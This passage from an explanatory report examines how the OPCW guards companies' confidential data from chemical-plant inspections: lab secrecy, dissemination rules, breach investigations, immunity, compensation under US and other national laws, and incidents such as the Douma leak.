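Samples that leave an inspected site go to designated laboratories, which the OPCW has approved for such work. The OPCW recognises in its policy that analysing a sample could reveal confidential information unrelated to the treaty, such as the identity of the thiodiglycol plant's catalyst.

Laboratories must sign secrecy agreements that bind each person who has access. The Director-General, or one senior official with delegated authority, must approve the access, limit it to the minimum the work requires and notify the government concerned. The Secretariat may assess beforehand how well a laboratory protects confidential information, but the policy does not require this. After the analysis, the laboratory destroys the sample or returns it to the Secretariat, and the government that supplied it must be told which. Laboratory staff may not pass information to anyone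 else without written authorisation.

Outside experts whom the OPCW consults have to meet similar conditions. Eleven designated laboratories were also using SIX by April 2026, each limited to two users.

A chemist who breaks a secrecy agreement can face consequences, but still knows what was in the sample and could reveal it. American plants face this risk only from laboratories in the United States, because the country bans sending samples abroad.

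### Who runs the system and who audits it

The Director-General has primary responsibility for protecting confidential information. The Office of Confidentiality and Security, which is part of the Director-General's office according to OPCW's *Office of Confidentiality and Security*, supervises this work day to day. One of its two sections protects information and computer systems and helps governments apply the confidentiality rules. The other looks after the safety of workplaces and the OPCW's property.

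The Office of Internal Oversight audits the system, and the policy requires the Secretariat to keep this office separate from the units that run the system. In 2019 its auditors examined access controls, logging and monitoring on the Security Critical Network, which is probably the classified network described above. They also audited how one group of inspectors applied the confidentiality rules, but that group worked on the destruction of chemical weapons, so the audit did not directly test how industry inspectors handle companies' secrets. The OPCW's list of internal oversight work for 2022 again included information systems and confidentiality audits.

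The Director-General supervises both the operation and the auditing of the system, so the two are not fully separate. Governments learn how the system is working mainly from the Director-General's yearly report to the Conference of the States Parties, which includes all OPCW members. The report must cover the volume of confidential material, the number of clearances, reported losses, and actual or alleged breaches.

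### Passing information on and publishing it

Under the policy, who has to agree to sharing information depends on whether it is being disseminated or released. Dissemination means passing it to people inside the OPCW, to member governments, or to approved outsiders such as laboratories. Release means passing it beyond these groups, for example to the press, a company, a non-member government or another international organisation.

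| Recipient | What the Secretariat may send | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| All States Parties | Declarations and general reports on verification | Nobody; the Annex requires the OPCW to provide these |
| One State Party with a particular need | Other confidential information, such as an inspection report | The Director-General or a delegate, and the government that supplied the information or that it concerns |
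| A designated laboratory or expert | The minimum needed for the task | The Director-General or a delegate, who notifies the government concerned |
| Another international organisation | Confidential information that the treaty's work requires | The government concerned; otherwise the Conference or the Executive Council |
| The public | General information, or unclassified information about a country | The Director-General, plus the country if the information concerns it |

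In the first row, the Secretariat distributes redacted declarations twice a year to the governments that request them. The second row could apply if a country doubted whether the thiodiglycol plant was complying and asked for clarification. The Secretariat could send that country the inspection report only after the Director-General or the delegate had confirmed that the country needed it and the U.S. government had agreed.

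The OPCW is most likely to release confidential information to another organisation when a dispute reaches the United Nations. For example, the Executive Council might refer a country's suspected violation to the Security Council and include confidential plant data in the evidence. The Director-General must first confirm that the other organisation can protect the information and must conclude an arrangement with it. The release can carry conditions, such as returning the papers after a set period, or showing them on a screen during a meeting without handing out copies.

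The policy is unclear about what happens if the government concerned refuses to consent to a release. One paragraph gives the decision to the Conference or the Executive Council when the government has not consented. Another requires the Director-General to obtain the government's written consent, but adds that a country may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. A government could cite the consent requirement to oppose the release of evidence against itself, and its opponents could cite the limit on withholding consent.

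In 2008 the OPCW said its standard practice was to strictly control even unclassified information from governments. The company has no formal say in any row of the table. If its government agreed to publish the plant's output, the company could seek a remedy only under national law.

### Protection by recipient governments

Before receiving confidential information, a laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement, and another international organisation must satisfy the Director-General that it can protect the information. Member governments receive the declarations without having to do either.

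The Convention requires governments that receive the information to treat it as confidential, use it only in connection with the treaty, and protect it according to its classification. The main standard is how well a country protects its own comparable information, so a government that guards its own companies' data poorly could meet it while guarding an American company's data just as poorly. The policy also asks governments to adopt measures consistent with the Secretariat's handling principles, but leaves the details to them.

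This gap dates from the drafting of the policy. The experts who completed the draft explained in the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) that the policy dealt with the OPCW and its relations with governments, and so did not prescribe what governments should do internally. They suggested that bilateral agreements could fill in the details, and stressed the importance of credible sanctions for serious breaches. The 2017 version keeps both the limitation and the suggestion of bilateral agreements.

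The OPCW checks on governments that receive its confidential information mainly by asking them how they handle it. Governments must answer, and under the policy they must also name the individuals who received the information. The Director-General may ask one government or require regular reports from all of them. At a minimum, a government's reply should confirm that it meets the required standard.

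Such a reply can expose a government that has no procedures at all, and a list of names would help an investigator after a leak. But the government is describing its own conduct, and the policy does not provide for anyone from the OPCW to visit its offices and check. The Director-General's yearly report is not specifically required to cover these requests or the replies, so other governments may not learn how often the Director-General makes them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) called governments' support and cooperation "essential to the integrity of the confidentiality regime".

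The risk grows with the number of recipients, and one careless government can account for much of it. In 2025 the Secretariat used SIX to send redacted declarations to 35 States Parties. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the thiodiglycol plant's data in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak is:

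1 − 0.999³⁵ ≈ 3.4 per cent

If one of the 35 is careless and has a 1 in 20 chance, the figure rises to about 8.2 per cent:

1 − (0.999³⁴ × 0.95) ≈ 8.2 per cent

Improving security at the other 34 governments could then lower the total probability of a leak only to 5 per cent. The thiodiglycol company's declared data is therefore no safer than it is with the least secure government that holds it, however careful the Secretariat is. If all 192 other members received the data and each had the original 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the total probability would be about 17.5 per cent.

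A leak from a recipient government would usually reveal less than one from the inspected plant or the Secretariat. Recipient governments routinely get declarations, so a rival might learn from a leak that the plant makes 52 tonnes a year, if that figure was not redacted. The declarations would not include the reactor diagram, the customer list or the sample results. An inspection report sent to a single government would reveal more, but the plant's own government would first have to agree to send it.

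The country that requests a challenge inspection may send an observer, who may see confidential information at the plant if the inspected country lets them in. The policy makes the requesting country responsible for the observer's conduct and requires it to ensure that effective legal penalties are available if the observer breaks confidentiality. For its own officials who read declarations, it need only take the legal and administrative measures it judges necessary. The stricter rule for observers has never been tested, because no country has requested a challenge inspection.

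## Responding to a leak, and who pays

If a government that receives the thiodiglycol plant's data leaks it, or an OPCW staff member does, the Director-General must investigate. The investigation can end a career or lead to a prosecution, but it does not compensate the company. Whether the company recovers its losses depends mainly on the law of its own country.

### Breaches and violations

Under the OPCW policy on confidentiality, a breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, a government or a private body, whatever the intention or the consequences. An official who mistakenly sends a plant's declaration to the wrong embassy commits a breach, even if the embassy returns it the same day.

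A person commits a violation by breaking the rules for handling information in a way that creates a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure, whether or not a disclosure follows. An analyst who leaves an inspection report in a hotel room overnight has probably committed a violation. If a stranger reads the report, there has also been a breach. Violations and breaches overlap a good deal in practice, but the distinction is useful because the theft of a secret often leaves no trace. The Director-General can discipline the analyst for carelessness without proving that anyone read the report.

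### Starting an investigation

The Director-General must investigate if a State Party alleges a breach or if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, meaning specific facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The suspect can be an OPCW employee or contractor, an outside laboratory, or an official of a member government.

A company cannot make an allegation that obliges the Director-General to act. The policy does not restrict who may supply the facts behind a "sufficient indication", so the plant's manager could write to The Hague directly, but the Director-General would decide whether the facts were enough. The manager would do better to persuade the government to make the allegation, because the Director-General would then have to act.

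An allegation should be in writing and, as far as possible, identify the information disclosed, the time and place of the breach, and the damage. A company that discovers a leak because a cheaper copy of its product appears on the market will know the damage but probably not the time or place.

After deciding to proceed, the Director-General must immediately send written notice to the governments and staff involved. This notice is fair to someone who may be innocent, but it also warns a guilty inspector, who might then delete messages from a private phone.

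The Director-General directs the investigation personally, although a senior colleague may do the work. It begins with a preliminary review of whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to conclude that a violation had occurred. If there is no such case, the Director-General can close the investigation. If there is one, and the breach affects a country's interests, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is under way, but may give it details only with that country's consent.

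Investigators can then examine documents, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information. Staff have to answer factual questions related to their work, but investigators may not use coercion. Governments need to cooperate only "to the extent possible". Investigators may also consult people from industry, but only those a government has nominated, so the plant's manager needs a government's support to give evidence, despite probably understanding the stolen information better than anyone in The Hague.

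### Interim measures and the final report

Once there is a prima facie case against a serving employee, the Director-General can take interim measures before the final report. These include removing the employee from certain duties, cutting off their access to information, stopping their pay and, in a serious case, temporarily suspending them. The employee should receive a registered letter that gives the reasons and explains how to challenge the decision.

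The Director-General has less power over governments. If the evidence points to a member government, the Director-General can propose immediate action, but the Executive Council decides whether to take it. If the evidence points to a company or private person, the Director-General can ask the government with jurisdiction over them for help.

The policy sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. If one has lasted three months, the Director-General should send a progress report listing the steps taken and the reasons for the delay. It goes to everyone who will receive the full final report except the suspects. If the obstacles prove too great, the Director-General can close the investigation and ask that the Confidentiality Commission, a panel that settles disputes, consider the case.

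The final report has two versions. The full version gives the facts in detail and goes only to those directly involved, including the accused employees and the government that made the allegation. The other version omits confidential material. Any member government can ask for it, and the Director-General summarises it in the annual report on confidentiality. The policy does not list the company whose secret leaked among the recipients of either version, so its government would have to pass on the findings.

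If there was a breach, the report must assess how serious it was, based on whether it was deliberate, negligent or accidental, whether it broke a specific promise such as a secrecy agreement, how much damage it did or could do, and whether anyone profited. If there was no breach or violation, the report should clear the accused. It should also propose improvements to the rules.

### Punishing staff and waiving immunity

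The Director-General disciplines serving staff under the OPCW's staff rules, and they can appeal. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or a loss of benefits such as money in the OPCW's Provident Fund. Only the loss of benefits is likely to matter to a former inspector who has sold a valuable process and does not want to return.

Stronger punishment usually requires a criminal court, but inspectors' immunity is an obstacle to prosecution. In Britain, for example, the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* gives visiting inspectors several of the protections that diplomats have under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, including immunity from prosecution. Governments wanted inspectors to be able to report unwelcome findings without fear of arrest, but this immunity also protects inspectors who steal.

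The Director-General may waive immunity, but the policy limits this to serious breaches in which the investigation has established individual responsibility and someone has suffered damage as a result. An inspector caught selling information might therefore keep immunity if the buyer has not yet used it, because there may be no damage yet.

The Verification Annex adds two conditions for waiving the immunity of inspection team members. The Director-General must believe that immunity would impede the course of justice and that a waiver would not harm the implementation of the treaty. The second condition could justify a refusal if, for example, a trial would expose the secrets of other plants. The waiver must also be explicit, and the policy allows an appeal against it.

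Former staff may keep immunity for what they did while working for the OPCW. But an inspector who memorises a plant's process settings, resigns and sells them a year later probably has no immunity for the sale. The OPCW has fewer ways to punish a former inspector than a serving one, but the former inspector may be easier to prosecute.

After a waiver, a member government should bring proceedings if the Director-General or the injured country asks. Each government still decides whether its own law applies, and a waiver achieves little in a country where disclosing the information is not a crime. If the culprit lives in a country outside the treaty, the Director-General can only ask the Executive Council or the Conference for permission to encourage that country to act.

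A government responsible for a leak must explain in full how it handled the information and take appropriate legal action. The Director-General may also ask the Executive Council for further measures, but the breach procedures set no penalty for the government itself.

### The OPCW's exemption from liability

Under the OPCW Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by members of the Technical Secretariat. The rule has no exception for deliberate theft or for gross negligence by managers. If an inspector sells the thiodiglycol plant's process settings, neither the company nor its government can recover the loss from the OPCW, even if the Secretariat's managers had ignored warnings about that inspector.

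The policy leaves compensation, among other matters, to individual governments, which can make further arrangements with the OPCW.

### The Confidentiality Commission

The Annex requires a commission to handle disputes over breaches that involve both a State Party and the OPCW. Each country may nominate one of its citizens, and the Conference of the States Parties appoints 20 of the nominees, four from each of the treaty's five regions. Their first term is two years. They serve as individuals and should know about a relevant field, such as dispute resolution, the chemical industry, data security or international law. They may not hold another OPCW post or have financial ties to it, and must step aside from any dispute where they have a conflict of interest.

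The Commission can hear disputes between a State Party and the OPCW, disputes that the Conference refers to it, and disputes that two States Parties agree to bring. A government that is dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can also ask for the Commission to meet, once consultation has failed to settle the matter. A company cannot bring a case, so the thiodiglycol plant's complaint would never reach the Commission if the U.S. government decided that a dispute with the OPCW was not worth the trouble.

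The Commission first tries to get the two sides to agree, usually through mediation by five of its members, one from each region. If they fail to agree, it writes a report that sets out the facts and recommends what to do next. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of all its members (14 votes). Its recommendations do not bind either side, but the OPCW's governing bodies can use them as grounds for action.

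The policy lets two States Parties agree in advance to accept a binding decision from the Commission, but only in disputes with each other. A dispute over a corrupt inspector would normally be between a State Party and the OPCW, so the injured country could not get a binding ruling this way even if the OPCW were willing. Governments accepted intrusive inspections but did not give an international panel the power to order anyone to pay for the consequences.

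### Compensation in the United States

In the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, Congress gave American companies an unusual remedy by making their own government liable for the conduct of international inspectors. The liability rules are in Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

The first route is a claim for a "taking". The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If an international inspector stole a company's secret, the company might struggle to show that the U.S. government had taken anything. The Act avoids this problem by treating action under the treaty as action by the United States for a public purpose. The company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a court in Washington that hears money claims against the government, or in a federal district court if it claims no more than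 $10,000.

The company must give the National Authority at least a year's notice before filing a claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year the authority must seek redress by diplomatic and other means. The waiting period does not count towards any time limit for suing.

At trial the company need only establish a prima facie case that an act or omission by an OPCW official led to the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its proprietary information. The government must then disprove the claim. This helps the company a great deal, because it can rarely prove what an inspector said in private. The court considers the value and significance of the information, how easily others could obtain it, how far it consists of patents, trade secrets or other protected property, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

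If an inspector or U.S. official commits a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as the theft of a trade secret, the company can also sue the United States in a district court. The government cannot use sovereign immunity, which usually protects a state from lawsuits, as a defence against either type of claim.

Congress evidently expected that the government might have to pay for deliberate misconduct by OPCW staff. Other parts of the Act impose visa bans on staff who wilfully disclosed American business secrets and for whose conduct a court has found the United States liable. These provisions weaken the objection, which a government lawyer might still raise, that an inspector who sells secrets for private profit is not acting under the treaty.

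### Recovering the money and punishing disclosure

The Act makes it U.S. policy to recover whatever the Treasury pays out. If the inspector acted on their own country's orders and that country refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue it. The Act also imposes sanctions for at least ten years on the inspector and on any foreign person or company that knowingly encouraged or helped the disclosure. They lose access to American arms, controlled technology and bank loans, and the President must take steps to block their assets in the United States.

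A foreign government that knowingly helped with a leak faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the President waives them for national security reasons. The U.S. government may suspend the sanctions if the culprit repays the full amount. The visa bans also cover people who trade in the stolen information, officers and controlling shareholders of companies involved in the disclosure, and their spouses and young children.

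A current or former U.S. official who wilfully discloses business secrets, knowing that the law forbids it, also faces up to five years in prison, a fine or both, and may have to forfeit property. The same U.S. law covers employees of the Technical Secretariat, but prosecutors could not use it against anyone with immunity unless the Director-General waived that immunity.

The Commerce Department's definition of confidential business information, in *Part 718* of the BIS regulations, includes prices, research data, chemical structures and any "plant design, process, technology or operating method", so it covers the thiodiglycol plant's process settings. A company has to point out its own secrets during an inspection, but some fields on the declaration forms receive protection automatically, such as the detailed production data for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites. No field on the form for unlisted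 organic chemicals receives automatic protection, so a company that considers anything on that form secret must say so in a covering letter and give its reasons.

U.S. policy is to mark all plant information in declarations as Protected when sending it to The Hague, and to mark secrets revealed during inspections as Protected or Highly Protected.

The government can still disclose a company's information in some circumstances. Congressional committees can request it in writing, and other agencies can use it to enforce any law. Officials can also publish it if they decide this is in the national interest. They normally have to give the company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects, but can skip the notice for national security or law enforcement reasons.

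### Britain, South Africa and Australia

British law concentrates on punishing disclosure. Section 32 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it an offence to disclose information about a particular business obtained under the Act or the treaty, unless the company consents or an exception applies, such as for a criminal investigation, a public emergency or national security. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, less than half the American maximum, but the offence is broader. It applies to anyone, not only officials, and section 32 does not require the disclosure to be wilful.

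Section 32 protects information only while the business continues. If the thiodiglycol plant were in Britain and had closed, an official could legally pass on its process settings under that section, even though a rival might still pay for them.

Section 32 gives the company no right to compensation. The government itself cannot be guilty of an offence under the Act, although a court can declare its conduct unlawful and individual civil servants can be prosecuted. A British company seeking compensation would have to sue under the general law, for example for breach of confidence. Whom it could sue, and whether that person had any money, would matter far more than in the United States.

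Elsewhere, the penalty for a leak depends on where the offender can be tried. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) compared national laws in a seminar paper, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, and found that many of the countries they discussed had a law against disclosure. South African regulations allowed up to ten years in prison for breaking confidentiality. Canadian law prohibited people from knowingly passing on protected information without consent.

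Australia took the opposite approach to the United States on liability. Its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* has a section on secrecy, followed by one headed "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc." An Australian company that lost a secret to an international inspector could therefore expect much less help from its government than an American company could.

### An inspector sells the process settings

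Suppose an inspector studies the reactor diagram at the American thiodiglycol plant and later sells the temperatures, pressures and name of the catalyst to a rival abroad. The diagram never left the site, so the Secretariat's access logs have no record of it. The best evidence may be the plant's own record of who opened the sealed cabinet and for how long, and a company without such a record would have a weaker case.

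Eighteen months later the rival starts selling thiodiglycol at a lower price, and a former employee of the rival tells the American company about the purchase. The table shows what the company could expect from each remedy.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW investigation | The U.S. government makes an allegation; the Director-General investigates | No money, but perhaps useful findings through its government |
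| Dismissal or loss of benefits | The Director-General | No money |
| Prosecution of the inspector | The Director-General waives immunity, if it applies; a government prosecutes | No money under the OPCW rules |
| Confidentiality Commission | The U.S. government | At most a non-binding recommendation |
| Claim against the OPCW | Nobody can bring one successfully | Nothing |
| Claim against the United States | The company, after a year's notice for a taking | Compensation if it wins |
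| Lawsuit against the rival | The company, in a U.S. district court | Damages, if it can collect them |
| Sanctions on the inspector and rival | The U.S. government, after a court has held it liable | No money |

The Act expressly allows American companies to sue foreign people and businesses that acquired or used property as a result of an inspector's wrongdoing. Collecting the money may be harder than winning the case. A rival with American customers or bank accounts has something to lose if it doesn't pay, but one that sells only in its own region could ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country agreed to enforce it.

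The claim against the U.S. government is therefore the most promising. Suppose the rival's lower price costs the plant 20 tonnes of sales a year, on which it would have earned $3,000 a tonne, and the secret would otherwise have lasted eight more years:

20 × $3,000 × 8 = $480,000

If the court awards the full amount and the company spends $200,000 on lawyers and experts, the company keeps $280,000, about 58 per cent of its loss. But if the government persuades the court that the rival would have worked out the process by itself within four years, the award would fall to $240,000. After the same costs, the company would keep $40,000, about 8 per cent of its loss.

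These figures are invented, but they show why a small producer might decide not to sue. Legal costs do not fall in proportion to the value of the secret, and the company would keep losing $60,000 a year through the notice year and the trial. If the company won, the government could try to recover its payment from the inspector and the rival. The sanctions would give the rival a reason to pay if it wanted to do business with the United States.

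A British company in the same position would have the OPCW investigation, a possible prosecution and a lawsuit against the rival, but section 32 would not give it an equivalent claim against its own government. If it could not collect from the rival, it might recover nothing.

### The argument over the gap

Before Congress passed the Act, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned American clients about these problems in a 1997 advisory, republished by FindLaw. The firm said a private company would have difficulty recovering its losses, because federal law generally restricted suits against the government and the remaining remedies were costly and unlikely to cover the whole loss. It advised companies to disclose no more than the treaty required.

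The advisory also mentioned a way to put pressure on the OPCW. When the Senate approved the treaty, it provided for withholding U.S. funding unless the Director-General waived the immunity of anyone who had misappropriated business secrets. This condition conflicted with the discretion over waivers that the treaty gives the Director-General.

The 1998 Act fixed much of what the firm had criticized, though the cost and delay remain. It does not help companies in other countries, and international intellectual property law gives them little help. According to Tanzman and Kellman, none of the intellectual property treaties has specific procedures for disputes that arise from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the main ones do not protect confidential business information.

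The OPCW policy does not prescribe what countries do internally, so it leaves compensation to governments, just as it lets them decide how to handle declarations. Tanzman and Kellman also saw national legislation as the way to protect business secrets, and suggested criminal penalties, fines and civil liability for officials who disclose them.

There are practical reasons for the exemption too. Member governments fund the OPCW, so they would ultimately pay any damages it owed, and a large award could use up money meant for inspections. Claims would also be hard to judge. A company losing sales to a foreign competitor could blame an old inspection, and the OPCW might have to reveal other confidential information to defend itself.

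The claim that leaks are unlikely, which the Office of Technology Assessment made in 1993 about deliberate espionage, is a weaker defence of the exemption. If leaks are rare, a modest compensation fund with a cap on each payment would cost governments little and would protect a small company from a loss it could not survive. If they are common, the treaty's members should share the losses of the companies that accepted inspections. The difficulty of proving claims is a better reason for caution, although the U.S. Act shows that a legislature can write rules of evidence for them.

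## The record of industry inspections since 1997

Whether companies need a better remedy depends partly on how often secrets leak through inspections. None of the OPCW documents discussed below records an inspector disclosing a company's secret, and industry inspections are commonly said to have run for nearly three decades without a major breach of confidentiality. But two former inspectors leaked confidential information of another kind, and the way the OPCW found out suggests that it could easily miss the theft of a company's process.

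### Inspections, incidents and disputes

The Director-General reports on confidentiality every year, first to the Executive Council and then to the Conference of the States Parties. The public record of these reports can be very thin. For example, OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2021) states that the Council "considered and noted" the report for 2020 and forwarded it to the Conference. The Director-General's report for 2009 is much more informative and includes six years of incident figures.

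The table combines these figures with the inspection totals in the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025) and the more recent numbers from the opening section. The incidents for 2004 to 2009 include every lapse in handling confidential material that the OPCW's security office recorded, but those for 2023 and 2024 include only errors by governments. A dash means that these documents contain no figure.

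| Year | Industry inspections | Confidentiality incidents | Breaches | Disputes heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | 31 | – | 0 |
| 2005 | – | 35 | – | 0 |
| 2006 | – | 27 | – | 0 |
| 2007 | – | 32 | – | 0 |
| 2008 | – | 31 | – | 0 |
| 2009 | – | 36 | None by staff | 0 |
| 2015 | 241 | – | – | 0 |
| 2016 | 241 | – | – | 0 by May |
| 2017 | 241 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 241 | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 241 | – | Investigation into Douma leak begins | – |
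| 2020 | 82 | – | Two former inspectors responsible for serious breaches | – |
| 2021 | 80 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 160 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 196 | 25 | – | – |
| 2024 | 200 | 10 | None mentioned | – |
| 2025 | 200 | – | – | – |
| 2026, to 10 March | About 45 | – | – | – |

The OPCW carried out 2,123 industry inspections from 2015 to 2025, and it had been inspecting plants for more than 17 years before that.

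Most of the recorded incidents were mistakes by governments. Of the 36 in 2009, 29 occurred because a government sent confidential material to The Hague by a method the rules did not allow. In three of these cases, the material included information about another country. The Director-General did not report whether anyone had intercepted any of it, and in most cases nobody would know if they had.

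OPCW staff caused the other seven incidents by not following the procedures strictly, and the Secretariat concluded that none amounted to a breach. Readers cannot check that conclusion because the public report does not describe the incidents. The report also does not describe a 2008 incident involving a document from the OPCW's official series in enough detail to show whether the document concerned a company. The Director-General took that incident seriously enough to order quarterly checks on the unit responsible, which continued until the security office was satisfied in mid-2009.

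The evidence about missing documents is better. In the first half of 2009 the Secretariat checked about 28,000 registered documents in its secure archive and accounted for all of them, though it found some data-entry errors. Outside security auditors also approved the main controls on the classified network that year. These checks would probably have exposed a stolen file, but they could not show whether someone had read a file and described it to a competitor.

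The Secretariat knows less about how governments handle the information they receive. It asks them each year, but by the end of 2009 only 98 States Parties, a little over half the membership, had ever answered. One country answered for the first time that year. The Director-General reminded those that had not answered that the Convention required them to.

Governments may have improved since then. They made 25 handling errors in 2023 and 10 in 2024, a fall that followed training at regional meetings. But two years are too few to establish a trend, and the 2023 figure was not far below the 29 errors of 2009.

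In May 2016 the OPCW reported that nobody had yet asked the Confidentiality Commission, created in 1997, to resolve a dispute (OPCW 2016). Its members practise for disputes, and simulated one at their 2018 meeting (OPCW 2018). The exercise planned for 2024 covered conciliation and arbitration.

Nineteen years passed without a dispute, but this is weak evidence about leaks, because companies cannot bring cases. It mainly shows that no government had thought a case worthwhile.

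### Attacks from outside

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, next to the OPCW's headquarters. The officers had parked a hired car at the neighbouring hotel with equipment in the boot for breaking into Wi-Fi networks at close range. The Dutch government expelled them and, that October, made the case public. Dutch officials said they had disrupted the operation. Russia denied trying to hack the organisation.

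The OPCW was then working on two cases in which Russia had a strong interest: the nerve agent attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and an alleged chemical attack in Douma by the Syrian government, Russia's ally. These cases were the likely target, and nothing in the Dutch account suggested that the officers obtained company data.

The attempt still matters to companies, because the OPCW keeps their declarations and inspection reports too. The confidentiality policy requires staff to keep confidential files on a classified network, so access to the office Wi-Fi should not have been enough to read them. But an attacker who can read ordinary e-mail may learn who handles which files, or find something that a careless employee put in the wrong place. Dutch officials also said the four men had planned to travel on to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses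 samples for the OPCW. Information may be easier to steal from one of the OPCW's partners than from the OPCW itself.

On 3 December 2021 Kurdish demonstrators, who accused Turkey of using chemical weapons, forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters. The OPCW then carried out a full risk assessment and rebuilt the entrance lobby with new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass. At the end of 2024 it still needed €6 million for work on the gates, guard house, perimeter fence and intrusion detection to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards. The OPCW's account of the repairs does not mention any lost documents.

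Attempts to break into the OPCW's computer systems continue. In 2024 its security office recorded a high volume of phishing and malware, much of it sophisticated and aimed at particular employees. That year the OPCW introduced a tool to control and monitor the accounts with the widest access to its systems.

### The Douma leak

The most serious known breach of confidentiality came from inside the OPCW. The Fact-Finding Mission, an OPCW team that investigates alleged chemical attacks in Syria, published its final report on Douma on 1 March 2019. About ten weeks later, a group of critics called the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media posted on its website an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene. The document looked like an official OPCW paper. Its author argued that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

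The Director-General opened an investigation in July 2019. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told governments that she had led it with the help of two outside investigators. The three interviewed 29 people and examined e-mail records. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) presents the results and identifies the two men responsible only as Inspector A and Inspector B.

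Inspector A was not a member of the Fact-Finding Mission but had helped it in Syria. In July 2018 he contacted companies without permission about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the team leader told him to stop. He went to university professors instead and told them that the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's order. He assured the official that he would give the university only open-source material.

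He gave the professors a USB drive, on which investigators later found documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected. He also sent the professors drafts from his personal Gmail account and showed the finished assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know its contents.

Inspector B had worked on the interim Douma report and left the OPCW at the end of August 2018. He continued to discuss Highly Protected information about the case with staff there, some of whom had no need to know it. As late as August 2019, he was trying to recruit staff to his campaign against the final report.

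The investigators concluded that both men had deliberately broken the rules and that the breaches were serious. They could not establish who had given the assessment to the website, partly because both men refused to cooperate and Inspector A would not name everyone he had shown it to.

The leaked material was about a war crime investigation, and the published findings do not mention any company's data, so the claim about industry inspections still holds in that narrow sense. But the leaked documents had the same classification as a company's process diagrams, and the men who disclosed them were bound by the same secrecy agreements as the inspectors who visit chemical plants.

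Both inspectors were also experienced. Inspector A had worked at the OPCW for about 11 years in two periods, and Inspector B for about 16. Both had been promoted to team leader during their first period. The OPCW responded by adding a compulsory training programme, requiring staff to declare each year that they understood their duties, and reviewing its rules against those of six other international organisations. Training may prevent mistakes like the seven that staff made in 2009, but it is unlikely to stop someone who knows the rules and has decided to break them.

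For a company, the timing is the most worrying part. Inspector A first approached the professors in August 2018, but the inquiry began only after the assessment became public nine months later. If he had given a thiodiglycol producer's process settings to a competitor, the competitor would have had good reason to keep them private, and no website post would have prompted an investigation.

The two men's motive makes the case less worrying. They wanted to change a public conclusion about Syria, and company secrets would not have helped them. An inspector who sells a chemical process needs a buyer and has to risk his career for money, which few inspectors may be willing to do.

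### What an absence of reported breaches can show

An inspector can memorise a production temperature, and a company may never learn that a competitor used it to improve a product. The value of a clean record as evidence therefore depends on the share of thefts that are discovered.

Suppose that one inspection in 100 leads to the theft of a secret, and that people discover one theft in 20. The 2,123 inspections from 2015 to 2025 would then have produced about 21 thefts. The probability that nobody discovered any of them would be:

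(1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²¹²³ ≈ 35 per cent

A clean record would therefore be quite likely even after 21 thefts. If people discovered half of all thefts, the result would be very different:

(1 − 0.01 × 0.5)²¹²³ ≈ 0.002 per cent

In that case a clean record would be strong evidence that thefts were much rarer than one in 100. Both sets of rates are invented, and nobody has measured the detection rate. Rohm and Haas's long investigation of its copied paint formula suggests that the detection rate for stolen chemical processes is not high.

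Even if a company discovers a theft, the public may not learn of it. The company may prefer not to tell customers and investors that it has lost its main advantage, and the full report of any investigation stays confidential. The OPCW did publish a fairly detailed account of the Douma case, but by then the leaked assessment was already on the internet.

The OPCW also decides which incidents count as breaches, and a major breach would embarrass it. That does not mean its staff misreport anything. Outside auditors reviewed its classified network in 2009, and the Douma report openly described how an employee had misled a senior official. But a company deciding how much to reveal would want evidence from someone other than the organisation it has to trust.

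American court records may offer some evidence of leaks, since companies there can sue their own government over one. A company that suffered a large loss would have good reason to sue, and a lawsuit would normally leave a public record. For large American firms, searching court files for such claims would be a better test than the absence of cases before the Confidentiality Commission. It would reveal little about small firms, which are less likely to sue.

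There is also reason to expect few thefts, whether or not anyone would report them, because the precautions at the plant leave an inspector little to take away and a spy has easier methods. The clean record is consistent with a low rate of theft, but could not by itself distinguish a low rate from a moderate one.

### What companies and governments report about the burden

The best-known cost figure is the Pentagon's forecast before ratification that each inspection would cost a company $200,000 to $500,000, which congressional analysts thought too high. At that rate, the 200 inspections in 2025 would have cost companies $40 million to $100 million.

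American companies must report their actual costs to the U.S. government after each inspection. Averages of these costs by class of plant and size of company would be far more useful than the Pentagon's range, particularly for small firms with no compliance department.

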